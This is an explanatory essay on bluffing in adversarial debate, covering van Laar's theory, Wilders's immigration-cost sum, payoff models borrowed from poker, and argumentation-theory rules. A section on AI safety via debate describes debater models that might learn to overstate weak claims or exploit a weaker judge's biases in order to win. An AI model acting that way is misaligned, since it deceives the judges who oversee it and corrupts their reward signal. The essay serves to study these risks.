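# Bluffing in adversarial debate: why unwarranted claims go unchallenged, and whether judges detect them

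## What a bluff in argument is

A bluff in argument is a claim or inference that someone presents as better supported than they believe it to be, in the hope that nobody will test it. The word comes from poker, where a player with a weak hand bets as if it were strong and takes the pot if everyone else folds. Arguers have no cards to reveal, but an opponent can do something close to calling a bet by asking for the support, which the speaker must then produce or lose the point. A bluff succeeds if the opponent stays silent, or if the opponent objects but the audience fails to see that the objection is right.

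In an adversarial debate, the arguer makes a claim, the challenger may contest it, and the judge decides who wins. The judge may be one person, a nation of voters or a computer model. The arguer addresses the challenger but is trying to persuade the judge, and most of what is peculiar about bluffing comes from that. The familiar cases come from politics. AI researchers have also had reason to care about bluffing since 2018, because one proposal for supervising very capable AI systems is to have two of them argue and a weaker judge pick the winner.

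### The promise that comes with an argument

In *Argumentative Bluff in Eristic Discussion* (2009), the argumentation theorist Jan Albert van Laar holds that anyone who offers an argument also implicitly claims that it is a good one. He calls this claim a pretence, but he uses the word neutrally, since a pretence can be fully justified. The arguer claims both to be reasonable, meaning that the argument meets the standards of fair discussion, and to be effective, meaning that it works against this particular opponent. In the version of the discussion game that van Laar models, an argument is effective only if the opponent would eventually accept its basic premises and every step from them to the conclusion.

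Suppose A says "p, therefore q" and B asks why q follows. This opens a smaller discussion of that step within the larger one. By offering the argument, A had already implied that A would win this smaller discussion. That implied claim was justified if A wins, but if A loses, then A, in van Laar's words, "apparently has bluffed or blundered".

An arguer bluffs when he deliberately implies that he can defend a point if challenged, while believing that he can't or that he has no good reason to think he can. If he doesn't realize this, he is blundering. The point may be a premise that he wrongly treats as common ground, or the step from premise to conclusion. When he is challenged and loses the sub-discussion, the judge can see that he couldn't defend the point, but not whether he knew that beforehand.

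### Neighbours of the bluff

An invented example helps separate bluffing from other kinds of bad or risky speech. A town council is debating whether to close its shopping street to cars. One councillor says, "The next town closed its street and sales there rose, so ours will rise too." She knows that sales there began to climb a year before the closure, and she is counting on nobody else having looked. Both of her facts are true, but she is bluffing about how strongly they support her conclusion.

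Now suppose she had misread the dates and thought the rise came afterwards. She would make the same speech, and a challenger who knew the dates would beat her in the same way, but she would have blundered rather than bluffed.

If sales in the next town had fallen and she knowingly said they had risen, she would be lying. Anyone who lies in a premise is also bluffing, because they pretend that the premise would survive a challenge. But the first version of her speech shows that a speaker can bluff without lying, because a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with her statements about the next town.

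Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A councillor who says that sales rose "something like twelve per cent" because the number sounds good, with no interest in the real one, is bullshitting. A bluffer has paid enough attention to the truth to know where the gap in her argument is, and she avoids it. The distinction is blurry, though, because a speaker who realises that he has no idea and speaks firmly anyway also fits van Laar's definition of bluffing.

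A person can argue a weak case without bluffing. The councillor might say, "One town is thin evidence and the dates are awkward, but it is the closest comparison we have, and I think it favours closing." She is arguing as well as she can for a poorly supported position, and she doesn't claim more support than she has.

The last thing to distinguish from a bluff is a claim that is true but unsupported. Suppose a colleague says he has a feeling that sales will rise, and they do. He did not bluff, because he presented the claim as a hunch. If he had said that the evidence proved it, knowing that he had none, he would have been bluffing even though sales later rose. Because a bluffer can be right about the conclusion, a judge who checks only whether the winner had the correct answer can miss a bluff.

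### One hundred billion euros

In van Laar's imagined example, a politician such as Geert Wilders, leader of the Dutch Party for Freedom, argues that each non-Western immigrant family costs 230,000 euros, "so the multi-cultural project costs us 100 billion Euros". The official record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, shows that Wilders made nearly this argument in the budget debate of 17 September 2008. He cited a study by the Centraal Planbureau (CPB), the Dutch government's economic research bureau, for the 230,000 figure, then said that this comes to 100 billion in total. The "so" is van Laar's wording, but Wilders clearly based the total on the figure per family.

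A total of 100 billion at 230,000 per family requires about 435,000 such families. Wilders did not say how many there were when he stated the total, so the number of families is an unstated premise. The obvious first challenge would be to ask for it.

There was more to ask about the 230,000 euros. Nine months before the speech, *De allochtone economie van het CPB* (Kotan, 2007) had explained the figure. It is the present value of the public spending a model family receives over a lifetime, minus the taxes it pays. The parents both arrive at age 25 and account for 43,000 euros each. Their children arrive at ages 0 and 5 and account for 68,000 and 76,000. A couple who arrived at 25 and had no children would account for only 86,000. Anyone who multiplies 230,000 by the number of families therefore assumes that the families resemble the model on average. Wilders also treated the lifetime estimate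 as money already gone, listing what the country could have bought with it.

Kotan also disputed the 230,000 figure. Its source, CPB's 2003 study *Immigration and the Dutch Economy*, had warned that its lifetime results were sensitive to an "inevitably arbitrary" choice about how to assign the cost of public goods such as defence. Kotan changed the treatment of public goods and two other assumptions, and calculated that a family would add about 84,000 euros to the public purse. One of his changes stops attributing the estimated cost of discrimination to the migrants. That is a judgement about who is responsible for a shortfall and brings the treasury no extra money, so his figure does not simply replace CPB's, but it does show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

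The speech was a bluff only if Wilders himself thought the total was unwarranted, and his words are not enough to tell. He may have had a count of families in mind, or taken the total from someone else and trusted it. Whatever he believed, the example shows how an inference with a missing premise can pass as simple arithmetic.

It also shows that challenging well is hard. Van Laar calls the reasoning very weak because the sum may have left out the money the families bring in, and because nobody has said what other families cost. The second objection is good. According to Kotan, the bureau's own figures put an average native Dutch family of four at minus 72,000 euros. The first objection largely fails, because the 230,000 was already net of taxes. A member of parliament who had raised it would have got a clear answer and looked foolish, and the number of families would still have been missing.

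A word or two can change how strongly a speaker commits to a claim. Had Wilders said "of course that comes to 100 billion", anyone who questioned the figure would have seemed unable to do the sum, but a good question would also have done him more damage. "Probably" would have committed him to less. Van Laar calls such phrases strengthening and weakening devices. A speaker can also strengthen a pretence by acting as though the opponent has already accepted it and building the next argument on it. Something like this happened in the Tweede Kamer. The next two members to interrupt, Pechtold of the party D66 and Halsema of GroenLinks, attacked Wilders's record and his remedies but did not question the sum. When he resumed, he built on the total, saying that it did not even include the costs of extra crime. Pechtold and Halsema may have had good reason not to challenge it, since a failed challenge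 also hurts the challenger.

### Winning and resolving

Van Laar places bluffing in eristic discussion, named after the Greek word for strife. *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014) traces the notion from its origin in Greece, where it was linked with the sophists, to present-day theory. In the modern sense, each side in an eristic discussion tries to look like the better debater before an audience. Van Laar's examples include politicians trying to outmanoeuvre one another, academics out to humiliate a rival, and the confrontations in Plato's *Euthydemus*. The audience judges who is winning, but it consists mostly of laypeople who know little about the topic or about debating technique, so they have reason to take an experienced speaker's word for how the contest is going. Through pretence alone, the speaker tells them, as van Laar puts it, "trust me, you can assign me the point".

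Even in this game, each side must let the other speak, avoid threats and lies, and keep its contributions at least slightly relevant to the disagreement. An arguer must also appear reasonable, because an obviously unreasonable speaker doesn't seem to be persuading anyone. A bluff suits these conditions well because it has the form of a proper argument, and its defect stays hidden unless someone asks about it.

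A critical discussion, by contrast, is an idealised exchange that aims to resolve a disagreement on its merits. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) describe four stages, in which the parties state their difference of opinion, establish shared starting points, defend their standpoints against criticism, and determine the result. Because the procedure depends on criticism, a failed objection should carry no heavy penalty. A bluffer has little to gain, since the opponent can ask for support at almost no risk and neither side is trying to impress an audience.

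Real debates mix the two. Members of a parliament, for example, are supposed to work out what the country should do, but they also want votes. Van Laar concedes that it is often hard to show that a particular conversation is eristic, because the type depends partly on the participants' aims, and few people admit that they want to look clever. He models how such exchanges work and leaves it to empirical research to test whether the model fits actual disputes. Theorists disagree about whether the rules of critical discussion apply to people who are merely trying to win, and van Laar holds that they do.

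### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two strong AI models take turns as arguer and challenger before a less capable judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for training systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and each model learns to maximise its chance of winning. In later work, a weaker AI model often replaces the human judge. The verdict may serve as a training reward, which leads the models to produce more of whatever won. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. For example,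 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge identifies correct answers more accurately with debate than with consultancy or the answer alone.

The designers want a sound answer to the question, as in a critical discussion, but the incentives are those of an eristic discussion. Each model gains by convincing a judge who cannot fully check its claims, much as a politician gains by convincing viewers who do not know how many families there are. Irving and colleagues wrote that for these incentives to produce sound answers, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Where it does hold, the opponent exposes a model that overclaims, and honesty becomes the winning strategy.

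To defeat a bluff, the opponent has to find the weak step and think it worth attacking, and the judge then has to follow the attack. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises the concern that people often rely on biases which advanced systems may learn to exploit.

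A bluff is intentional, and this part of the definition fits AI models less easily than it fits politicians. A model trained on verdicts might come to state weak steps confidently simply because confident statements won, without anything that could be called a plan. This looks the same to the judge as an intentional bluff, but the difference matters a good deal to whoever trains the model. A model could perhaps learn to disclose a weakness in its argument if it carries information about that weakness, which a model that has merely made a mistake does not.

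## When a bluff pays and when it is worth calling

Van Laar explains why bluffs succeed by comparing what a challenger can lose by attacking a doubtful claim in front of an audience with what they lose by letting it pass. If the challenger stays silent, the audience credits the arguer with a sound argument, and the challenger falls behind by a small, predictable amount. If the challenger attacks, the two argue about the disputed step. A challenger who wins that exchange cancels the arguer's gain and looks sharp, but one who has to withdraw the objection loses more than they would have by staying silent and may also be ridiculed.

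Suppose an opponent of the town councillor suspects that sales in the next town began to rise before it closed its street, but he isn't sure. If he asks about the dates and she has no answer, she loses her best argument. If she pulls out a chart showing that the rise came afterwards, he has helped her make her case. He has to weigh how likely each outcome is and how much it would help or hurt him. If the challenge is likely enough to fail, or failure would do enough damage, he should let the claim stand and accept the small loss. The councillor can work this out too, so she may decide the claim is worth the risk.

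Staying silent hurts the opponent only because lay listeners tend to give an experienced speaker credit for untested claims. If they waited for someone to test a claim before crediting it, or checked it themselves, the speaker would gain nothing from the opponent's silence.

Van Laar adds that always bluffing fails as a strategy, because a critic who discovers this knows that challenging will be worthwhile. In a footnote, he suggests examining such strategies with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

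### A model of a single claim

The model below is a deliberately crude formal version of van Laar's argument. It does not come from his work or any other publication, and its numbers are only illustrations.

The arguer has one possible claim and knows whether she can defend it. She can keep quiet, which scores nothing, or make the claim. If the challenger lets it pass, she gains *s* points from him. If he challenges it, she loses *L* points to him if she was bluffing and gains *H* points from him if the claim was warranted. *H* is larger than *s* because a claim that survives a challenge impresses the audience more than an untested one.

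The scoring is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Both sides know the three payoffs and how often the claims available to the arguer are unwarranted, and each wants the highest average score. We assume for now that the judge always rules correctly on a challenged claim.

Suppose that a share *q* of the claims the challenger hears are bluffs. Silence costs him *s* each time. A challenge wins him *L* with probability *q* and loses him *H* otherwise, so he does equally well either way when

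*qL* − (1 − *q*)*H* = −*s*, which gives *q* = (*H* − *s*)/(*H* + *L*).

If bluffs are more common than that, he should challenge every claim, and if they are rarer he should challenge none.

Now take an arguer whose claim is unwarranted, and suppose that the challenger attacks a share *c* of claims. A bluff earns her *s* when he is silent and costs her *L* when he isn't. It does exactly as well as keeping quiet when

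(1 − *c*)*s* − *cL* = 0, which gives *c* = *s*/(*s* + *L*).

With *s* = 1, *L* = 2 and *H* = 3, the challenger is indifferent when 40% of claims are bluffs, and the bluffer is indifferent when the challenger challenges one claim in three. If she bluffed more often, he would challenge everything, and she would have to stop. He would then have no reason to challenge, and she would gain by bluffing again. The game settles only when both act unpredictably at these rates, because neither then gains by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

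The 40% is the share of her claims that are bluffs, not the share of her unwarranted claims that she is willing to make. Suppose half of her possible claims are unwarranted. Out of 100 occasions, she has 50 warranted claims and makes them all. For bluffs to be 40% of what the challenger hears, she must add about 33, so she makes about two thirds of her 50 unwarranted claims.

Her bluffs earn her nothing on average, since the challenger attacks just often enough to cancel their profit. But bluffing raises what she earns from her good claims. He can't tell them from the bluffs, so he attacks a third of them too, and each good claim he attacks earns her 3 points instead of 1. Over the 100 occasions she collects about 83 points. If he knew that she never bluffed, he would never challenge her, and she would collect 50.

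The model also qualifies van Laar's remark about permanent bluffing. An arguer whose every claim is a bluff is worth challenging. But if only 30 of her 100 possible claims are unwarranted and she bluffs with all 30, then 30% of what the challenger hears is bluff. That is below the 40% threshold for challenging, so he should still say nothing. A speaker who usually has good arguments can therefore bluff whenever she lacks one, and her opponent does better not to challenge her even if he knows this.

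### The same game with cards

Poker theorists solved this game long ago. In the version in Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker*, both players put money into a pot, and one draws a card that only he sees and that is certain either to win or to lose. He then bets or checks (declines to bet). If he bets, the other player either folds or calls (pays the same amount to see the card). The pot corresponds to *s*, the bet to *L*, and the pot plus the bet to *H*, so the numbers above describe a bet of twice the pot. Their formulas give the same rates, with the second player calling a third of the time. They also show that if enough of the cards are winners, at least 60% in this example, the first player should always bluff and the second should always fold.

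When the bet equals the pot, calling is cheaper and should happen more often. Friedman (1971) calculates in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* that the opponent should call half the time. A player with a one-in-four chance of holding the winning hand should bluff with one in six of his losing hands, so that a third of his bets are bluffs.

In an even smaller game, two players each get one card from a three-card pack. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* shows that if the first player declines to bet, the second should bluff a third of the time with the lowest card. He should also call a third of the time when he holds the middle card and faces a bet. Whatever his temperament, a player who never bluffed in these games would win less, because opponents would learn to fold whenever he bet.

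Card players do not follow the formulas closely. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, Rapoport and colleagues (1997) had thirty pairs play three simplified poker games. The informed players bluffed too little, and the uninformed players called too much. Practice may help. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) compared experienced online players with novices and found that the experts began closer to the equilibrium rates of betting and calling, though both groups varied too much from person to person to fit the theory. The 40% and the one third are therefore more useful as benchmarks than as predictions of how debaters will behave. If debaters resemble Rapoport's players, they bluff less than the benchmarks suggest.

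Someone who is good at spotting bluffs can face more of them. *Biases in Bluffing* (Holm, 2004) analyses a game in which one player learns a hidden fact and makes a statement about it, and the other wins money by guessing whether the statement is true. In equilibrium, the first player lies more often when the second is better at detecting lies. When Holm had people play the game face to face, they told the truth more often than standard theory predicts.

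Something similar happens in the debate model, up to a point. Suppose the challenger recognises one bluff in four with certainty and can't tell about the rest. He attacks the ones he recognises, which leaves fewer bluffs among the other claims and gives him less reason to attack those on suspicion. The arguer responds by bluffing with eight ninths of her unwarranted claims instead of two thirds. But once he recognises more than a third of her bluffs, she loses more on those than she can gain on the rest, so she stops bluffing. Bluffing also stops in Kuhn's game if the bet is at least twice the initial stake, because a player with the lowest card knows that half the time the opponent holds the highest one and will certainly call.

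So an opponent who knows a little about the subject may not discourage bluffing at all, while one who knows somewhat more could end it. The effect changes this sharply only because the model assumes the arguer knows exactly how well informed her opponent is.

### Nobody turns over a card

Debate differs from poker after the call, because calling a debater's bluff starts another argument, and the judge decides who won it. In poker, the caller sees the other hand, and everyone at the table agrees about which is better. Van Laar notes that a critic has to estimate the chance of each verdict from the audience. The councillor's opponent may be right about the dates and still lose if the councillor convinces the audience that shoppers had heard about the plan and changed their habits early.

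Suppose that the judge wrongly clears a challenged bluff with probability *e*. The arguer then loses *L* only some of the time, and otherwise collects *H*, as if her claim had been sound. Her average loss from a challenged bluff falls from *L* to

(1 − *e*)*L* − *eH*.

If this replaces *L* in the challenger's condition, the denominator becomes (1 − *e*)(*H* + *L*). The share of bluffs needed to make a challenge worthwhile is therefore the old share, 40% with the same numbers, divided by 1 − *e*. The table assumes, as before, that half of the arguer's possible claims are unwarranted.

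| Chance that the judge clears a challenged bluff | Share of bluffs at which challenging breaks even | Unwarranted claims she bluffs with | Claims he challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | two thirds | one third |
| 10% | 44% | four fifths | two fifths |
| 20% | 50% | all | half at most |
| 30% | 57% | all | none |
| 60% | 100% | all | none |

When the judge clears one challenged bluff in five, the challenger breaks even only if half of the claims he hears are bluffs. Half is the highest possible share, because half of the arguer's possible claims are sound and she makes all of those. She can now bluff with every unwarranted claim. If the judge is any worse, challenging loses more on average than staying silent, so the challenger stops. Even a judge who would catch almost four in five challenged bluffs then does nothing to deter bluffing.

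This result assumes that the challenger knows only how often the arguer bluffs. If he is certain that a particular claim is a bluff, challenging it can be worthwhile even with a much worse judge. When the judge clears 40% of challenged bluffs, he gains nothing on average by challenging, but he would lose a point by staying silent. At 60%, he wins 2 points four times in ten and loses 3 points six times in ten, an average loss of 1 point, the same as for silence. At or above that rate, challenging is no better than silence, even when he is certain. In general, this happens when *e* reaches (*L* + *s*)/(*L* + *H*).

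Frequent challenges are poor evidence that a judge is accurate. As the judge's error rate rises from zero towards 20%, the challenger has to attack more claims to keep bluffing in check, so the rate of challenge rises from a third towards a half. Past 20%, it drops to zero. Debates before a somewhat unreliable judge could therefore look livelier than debates before a perfect one. This matters for AI debate, where the judge is less capable than the debaters by design.

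Judges can also make the opposite mistake and side with a challenger against a sound claim. If this happens one time in five and the judge makes no other errors, challenging a sound claim loses the challenger 2 points on average instead of 3, and the challenger breaks even when only a quarter of claims are bluffs. The arguer then bluffs less. But at an error rate of 40%, challenging a sound claim loses no more points than letting it pass, so the challenger may as well challenge everything. A judge who is easily impressed by objections discourages bluffs but also hurts people with good arguments.

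Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, studies drug tests for athletes that can give both false positives and false negatives. Even with free tests and officials who want to punish correctly, he finds no equilibrium in which athletes are certain to stay clean. If the officials were sure that an athlete was clean, they would attribute a positive result to a faulty test and ignore it, and the athlete could then dope safely.

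### Raising the stakes

Van Laar compares adding "of course" to a claim to raising a bet, and adding "probably" to lowering one. In the model, "of course" increases both *L* and *H*, and "probably" reduces both. In the table below, an unchallenged claim still earns 1 point whatever the wording, half of her possible claims are unwarranted, and the judge makes no errors.

| Wording | *L* | *H* | Claims he challenges | Unwarranted claims she bluffs with | Her points per 100 possible claims |
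|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 1 | 2 | one half | one half | 75 |
| Plain statement | 2 | 3 | one third | two thirds | 83 |
| "Of course" | 4 | 5 | one fifth | four fifths | 90 |

Strong wording protects bluffs because the challenger has more to lose, and it raises the arguer's overall score, but only if she uses it for good and bad claims alike. If she says "of course" only when her claim is weak, she reveals that she is bluffing. Ferguson and Ferguson similarly warn that a poker player who bets a different amount when bluffing gives the opponent information to exploit. In their game, a player who bets the same amount with every hand may as well bet the maximum. Debaters, however, have a reason to hold back, because the audience may tire of someone who is certain about everything, or may notice that she should have said "probably".

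The challenger can raise the stakes too. Van Laar's example is the reply "that's ridiculous", said in the hope that the arguer will back down. In the simple model this would be a mistake, because the challenger does worse whether or not the arguer is bluffing. Suppose the arguer loses 1 point by backing down, while standing firm leads to an argument at the "of course" stakes. An arguer who knows she is bluffing backs down, and the challenger gets 1 point where an ordinary challenge would have won him 2. An arguer with a sound claim stands firm and wins 5 points instead of 3.

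Scorn helps a challenger when the arguer isn't sure how good her claim is. The councillor may have read about the next town months ago and half forgotten the dates. If her opponent sounds certain, she may drop a claim she could have defended. Scorn also suits a challenger who has no particular objection and would lose an ordinary exchange, in which case he is the one bluffing.

An arguer who is challenged can also keep bluffing. Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a longer game in which the first player can bet again after the opponent calls. If each bet equals the pot, a player who is still bluffing at that stage should bet again two times in five. When her opponent asks about the dates, the councillor might likewise say that any economist would confirm the link. He then has to decide whether to challenge her again, with more at stake.

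### Penalties and reputation

Punishing bluffs more heavily discourages them in the zero-sum model, because every point the exposed bluffer loses goes to the challenger. If *L* rises from 2 to 4 and *H* stays at 3, challenging breaks even when 29% of claims are bluffs, down from 40%. Outside the model, an opponent doesn't always gain when a speaker is caught bluffing.

In Kirstein's simplest case, an athlete decides whether to dope and an official decides whether to pay for a reliable test, neither knowing the other's choice. In equilibrium, a harsher punishment lets the official test less often but does not reduce doping, because a smaller risk of a worse penalty deters just as well. How often the athlete dopes depends on what testing is worth to the official.

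The same thing happens in debate if the arguer's loss and the challenger's gain can differ. Suppose an exposed arguer loses 4 points but the challenger still gains only 2. The challenger now challenges one claim in five instead of one in three, and 40% of claims are still bluffs. If instead the arguer loses 2 points and the challenger gains 7, only 20% of claims are bluffs, and the challenger still challenges one in three. To reduce bluffing, an organiser should therefore reward challengers more for exposing it.

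Damage to a speaker's reputation mostly penalizes the speaker without rewarding the opponent who exposes her. If the opponent exposes the councillor tonight, audiences may trust her less for years, but the benefit goes largely to whoever debates her later. The model then predicts fewer challenges and as many bluffs as before. This equilibrium prediction depends on opponents challenging less often as the penalty grows. If they keep challenging out of habit, as Rapoport's players might, a heavier penalty does deter bluffing.

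Repeated debates also let opponents learn how often someone bluffs, but only if they challenge her, because an unchallenged bluff looks the same as an unchallenged good argument. At the equilibrium rates, someone who hears 100 of the councillor's claims would challenge about 33, expose about 13 bluffs and miss about 27 others. It can therefore make sense to challenge early, even at a loss, to learn how to treat her later claims.

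If the challenger could commit in advance to attacking slightly more than a third of all claims, whatever they were, the arguer would lose by bluffing and would stop. Kirstein points out that older theories of law enforcement implicitly assume that the authorities can make this kind of commitment. The commitment would not help the challenger. He would be attacking a third of the claims even though all of them were sound, and he would still lose about 83 points over 100 occasions. The audience would benefit because it would hear no bluffs. A moderator or broadcaster who checks claims at random has more reason than either debater to keep up such a rate.

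### The cost of arguing at all

In the model so far, the only drawback to a challenge is the risk of losing. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2010), in *Why argue?*, object to this kind of assumption in theories of argument generally. They sort the reasons for and against arguing into benefits, costs and dangers. Costs are what a person gives up whatever the outcome, such as time, breath, mental effort and the chance to do something else. Dangers are harmful consequences that may follow.

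If each challenge takes effort worth *k* points, the share of claims that must be bluffs for a challenge to break even becomes (*H* − *s* + *k*)/(*H* + *L*). With the original numbers, half a point of effort raises this share from 40% to 50%, as does a judge who clears one challenged bluff in five. A quarter of a point of effort combined with a judge who clears one challenged bluff in ten also raises it to 50%.

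Effort matters most for claims that are quick to make and slow to refute. Anyone could have asked Wilders in a few words how many families he was counting, but disputing his figure per family would have meant explaining how economists had calculated it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi observe that the effort of persuading someone grows as the argument goes on, while the benefit usually stays the same, except in quarrels, where continuing may bring more satisfaction or more chances to hurt the other side. So a politician who enjoys the fight may challenge a claim that a busier colleague would let go.

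The effort of making a challenge is also immediate and certain, while the benefit is uncertain and may come much later. People tend to give too much weight to what is immediate, so they may decline a challenge that would have been worth making, even by their own estimate of the points.

Winning the exchange may not get the challenger what he wants, either. Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish the chance of winning an argument from the chance that the win achieves its purpose. The councillor's opponent, who wants to keep the street open, may have an 80% chance of beating her on the dates but only a 50% chance that this would change the vote. If the two are independent, his challenge has a 40% chance of changing the vote.

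The most relevant danger here is that an argument can backfire. When a capable person tries hard to prove something and fails, listeners may take the failure as evidence that it is false. The same should apply to objections. If the opponent spends ten minutes attacking the councillor's claim and gets nowhere, the audience may conclude that the claim is solid. Preparation makes the opponent more likely to succeed, but it also makes a failed attack more damaging to him.

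A challenge can also draw attention to something that hurts the challenger. Paglieri and Castelfranchi imagine a man who asks a friend for a loan by pointing out that the friend lent him money last year, which reminds the friend that he was never repaid. If an opponent questions the councillor's evidence, she might similarly ask whether he owns a car park. People also generally take each other at their word in ordinary conversation, so expressing doubt without a reason seems rude.

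Paglieri and Castelfranchi reason from everyday examples and previous research, and they say their account badly needs empirical testing. Nobody has measured *s*, *L*, *H* or *k* for a real debate. The analysis partly applies to computer programs that argue with one another. These programs have no friendships to protect, but arguing still takes time and computing power, so Paglieri and Castelfranchi recommend designing them to argue only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. A program designed this way would let some bluffs pass for the same reason as the councillor's opponent.

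## How argumentation theory treats silence and dishonest moves

A bluff can benefit the speaker and still be a foul. Van Laar applies the rules of critical discussion to decide whether it is one. Under these rules, a speaker may not present a premise as agreed when the other side has not accepted it. Wilders broke this rule if he treated the number of immigrant families as common ground. A speaker also may not present the step from premise to conclusion as sufficient when it isn't. The speaker can defend the step only by showing that it follows a pattern of reasoning both parties accept. The councillor broke this rule when she offered the next town's sales as enough to show that sales in her own town would rise, although she knew that the dates did not fit.

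Neither rule depends on what the speaker believes. In this theory, a fallacy is a violation of a rule, so van Laar says that breaking the rule on purpose doesn't make the move more fallacious. The councillor who misread the dates commits the same fallacy as the one who knew them. A judge can therefore rule on the argument without knowing what the speaker believed, but can't use the rules alone to explain why a bluff is worse than an honest mistake.

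Breaches of the rules can also be hard to see. Van Eemeren writes in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse* that fallacies easily escape attention because they can look very similar to sound moves. Comparing one town with another is often a sound way to argue, and the councillor's comparison looks just like a sound one.

### Dancing and wrestling

The philosopher Douglas Walton instead judges an argument by how well it serves the goal of the conversation it belongs to, and different types of conversation have different goals. In 1995 Walton and Erik Krabbe wrote that in an eristic discussion "an outrageous fallacy may be the best and most successful technique" for persuading the audience. Van Laar reads this as suggesting that a contest can make a fallacy legitimate. Walton and Krabbe may mean less than that, since they still call the move a fallacy, but Van Laar's conclusion seems to follow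 from Walton's general test.

It is unclear how much bluffing the test would allow. The goal of an eristic discussion is to find out who is the better debater. Someone who bluffs calmly and gets away with it has shown some skill, as a poker player does, and van Laar grants that bluffing is legitimate by the contest's own standards to the extent that it helps rank the debaters correctly. But if the councillor succeeds only because nobody in the hall has seen the sales figures, the audience learns little about who argues better. Even this kind of contest forbids lying, so a councillor who invented the figures would also be breaking its rules.

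Van Laar himself holds that bluffing is inadmissible even in a contest. He considers the objection that this is like judging a wrestling match by the rules of dancing, and gives two replies. First, anyone who wants to know whether an argument is good may apply the standard for good arguments, whatever the speaker was trying to do. Second, the debaters themselves claim to be reasonable, so others can hold them to that claim.

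The first reply is right, but it doesn't show that the wrestlers have done anything wrong as wrestlers. The second does more to show this, but van Laar applies the claim to a debater's performance as a whole, not necessarily to every remark, so someone who argued fairly all evening and bluffed once could say that she had kept her word. His account of pretence gives a better answer. If anyone who offers an argument implies that this particular argument is reasonable, then the councillor breaks a promise as she makes it. It is less clear that speakers make such a promise in a debating competition, where everyone knows that the organisers assign the sides. Experiments could test whether ordinary audiences expect it of a politician.

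Van Laar presented the case at a conference in Windsor, Ontario, in June 2009, and George Boger wrote a response for the conference, *Commentary on van Laar* (2009). Other theorists keep a common standard but still take the setting into account. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser hold that the setting can determine how a general rule applies. When someone argues for a plan by pointing to its good consequences, the consequences that count are those for the public in a parliament and those for the child in a mediation between divorcing parents. Krabbe suggests that some conversations, such as a joint inquiry, require more cooperation than a critical discussion does.

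Van Laar points out that neither idea helps much with contests, because eristic debaters cooperate less than a critical discussion requires and are reluctant to take on extra commitments. An institution can still impose its own rules. Members of the Dutch parliament, for example, must address the Speaker instead of each other, even when they are trying to humiliate one another. For van Laar, the main reason to recognise a contest is that the analyst then knows to look for bluffs and for critics who keep quiet.

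### Silence as agreement

Logicians have studied argument by writing rules for artificial conversations, an approach that Charles Hamblin helped to found in 1970. Under these rules, each party's commitments are typically recorded in a public list. Jim Mackenzie's systems treat silence as assent, so a hearer who does not object to a statement counts as accepting it. This assumption is practical because a conversation would make little progress if people had to agree aloud to every remark.

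In competitive debating, many judges similarly treat an argument that the other team never answers as conceded, or "dropped". This keeps judges from filling in answers of their own, but it also gives debaters a strong incentive to make obscure claims. In *the dark arts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a competitive debater describes using an argument about Russia's readiness for a nuclear attack on the United States. Anyone who had studied nuclear doctrine would have found it ridiculous, and the debater's own partner stared while listening to it. The debater was counting on the judges and the other team not to have studied the subject, and called this winning by "outnerding" them.

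Van Laar argues that, at least in polemical debates, a critic's silence does not show that a claim is acceptable. The critic may have kept quiet only because a challenge was not worth the risk, as in the payoff model above.

Van Laar does think a silent critic has done something wrong, though it is hard to call it a fallacy because she has not violated any right of the other side. Her duty in a critical discussion is to test the other position systematically, and she has left part of it untested. He connects this with Krabbe's requirement that a reasonable participant try to win the discussion within the rules. In an eristic exchange, the critic stops trying to win the argument when she keeps quiet to win over the audience.

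How tempting it is to stay silent depends partly on who has the burden of proof. In a critical discussion, someone who doubts a claim can ask for support without proving anything herself. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) describes a stricter game, modelled on disputes in which each side knows some rules that the other doesn't. The opponent has to prove the opposite thesis, and a player who passes declares defeat. Under such rules, a member of parliament couldn't challenge Wilders just by asking how many families he was counting. She would have to argue that his total was wrong, perhaps with a count of her own, so bluffing would be much safer for him.

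Private knowledge makes bluffing even safer. In the games of *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020), some arguments are common knowledge, and each player gains a strategic advantage by holding others in reserve. A challenger therefore can't tell whether the arguer has a good answer ready. Choosing a move can also be computationally hard in these games, so a player may fall silent because she has not found the winning reply.

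### Three arguments and two attacks

Computer scientists often represent a dispute by a method that Dung introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). It ignores what the arguments are about and records only which ones attack which. The dispute in the town council might contain three:

- A: Sales rose in the next town after it closed its street, so ours will rise too.
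- B: Sales there began to rise a year before the closure.
- C: Shoppers had heard about the plan and changed their habits early.

Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* uses a version of argumentation theory in which each argument gets one of three labels. We accept an argument if we reject everything that attacks it, reject it if we accept at least one of its attackers, and abstain otherwise. For example, if argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B, then C has no attackers to reject, so we accept it. We must then reject B, and because B is A's only attacker, we accept A.

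If the councillor never thinks of C, we accept B and reject A. If her opponent never mentions B either, we accept A because, like C before, it has no argument against it. By definition, then, a bluff wins if nobody challenges it, including when it comes last. The councillor's story about the shoppers rescues her argument even if she made it up on the spot.

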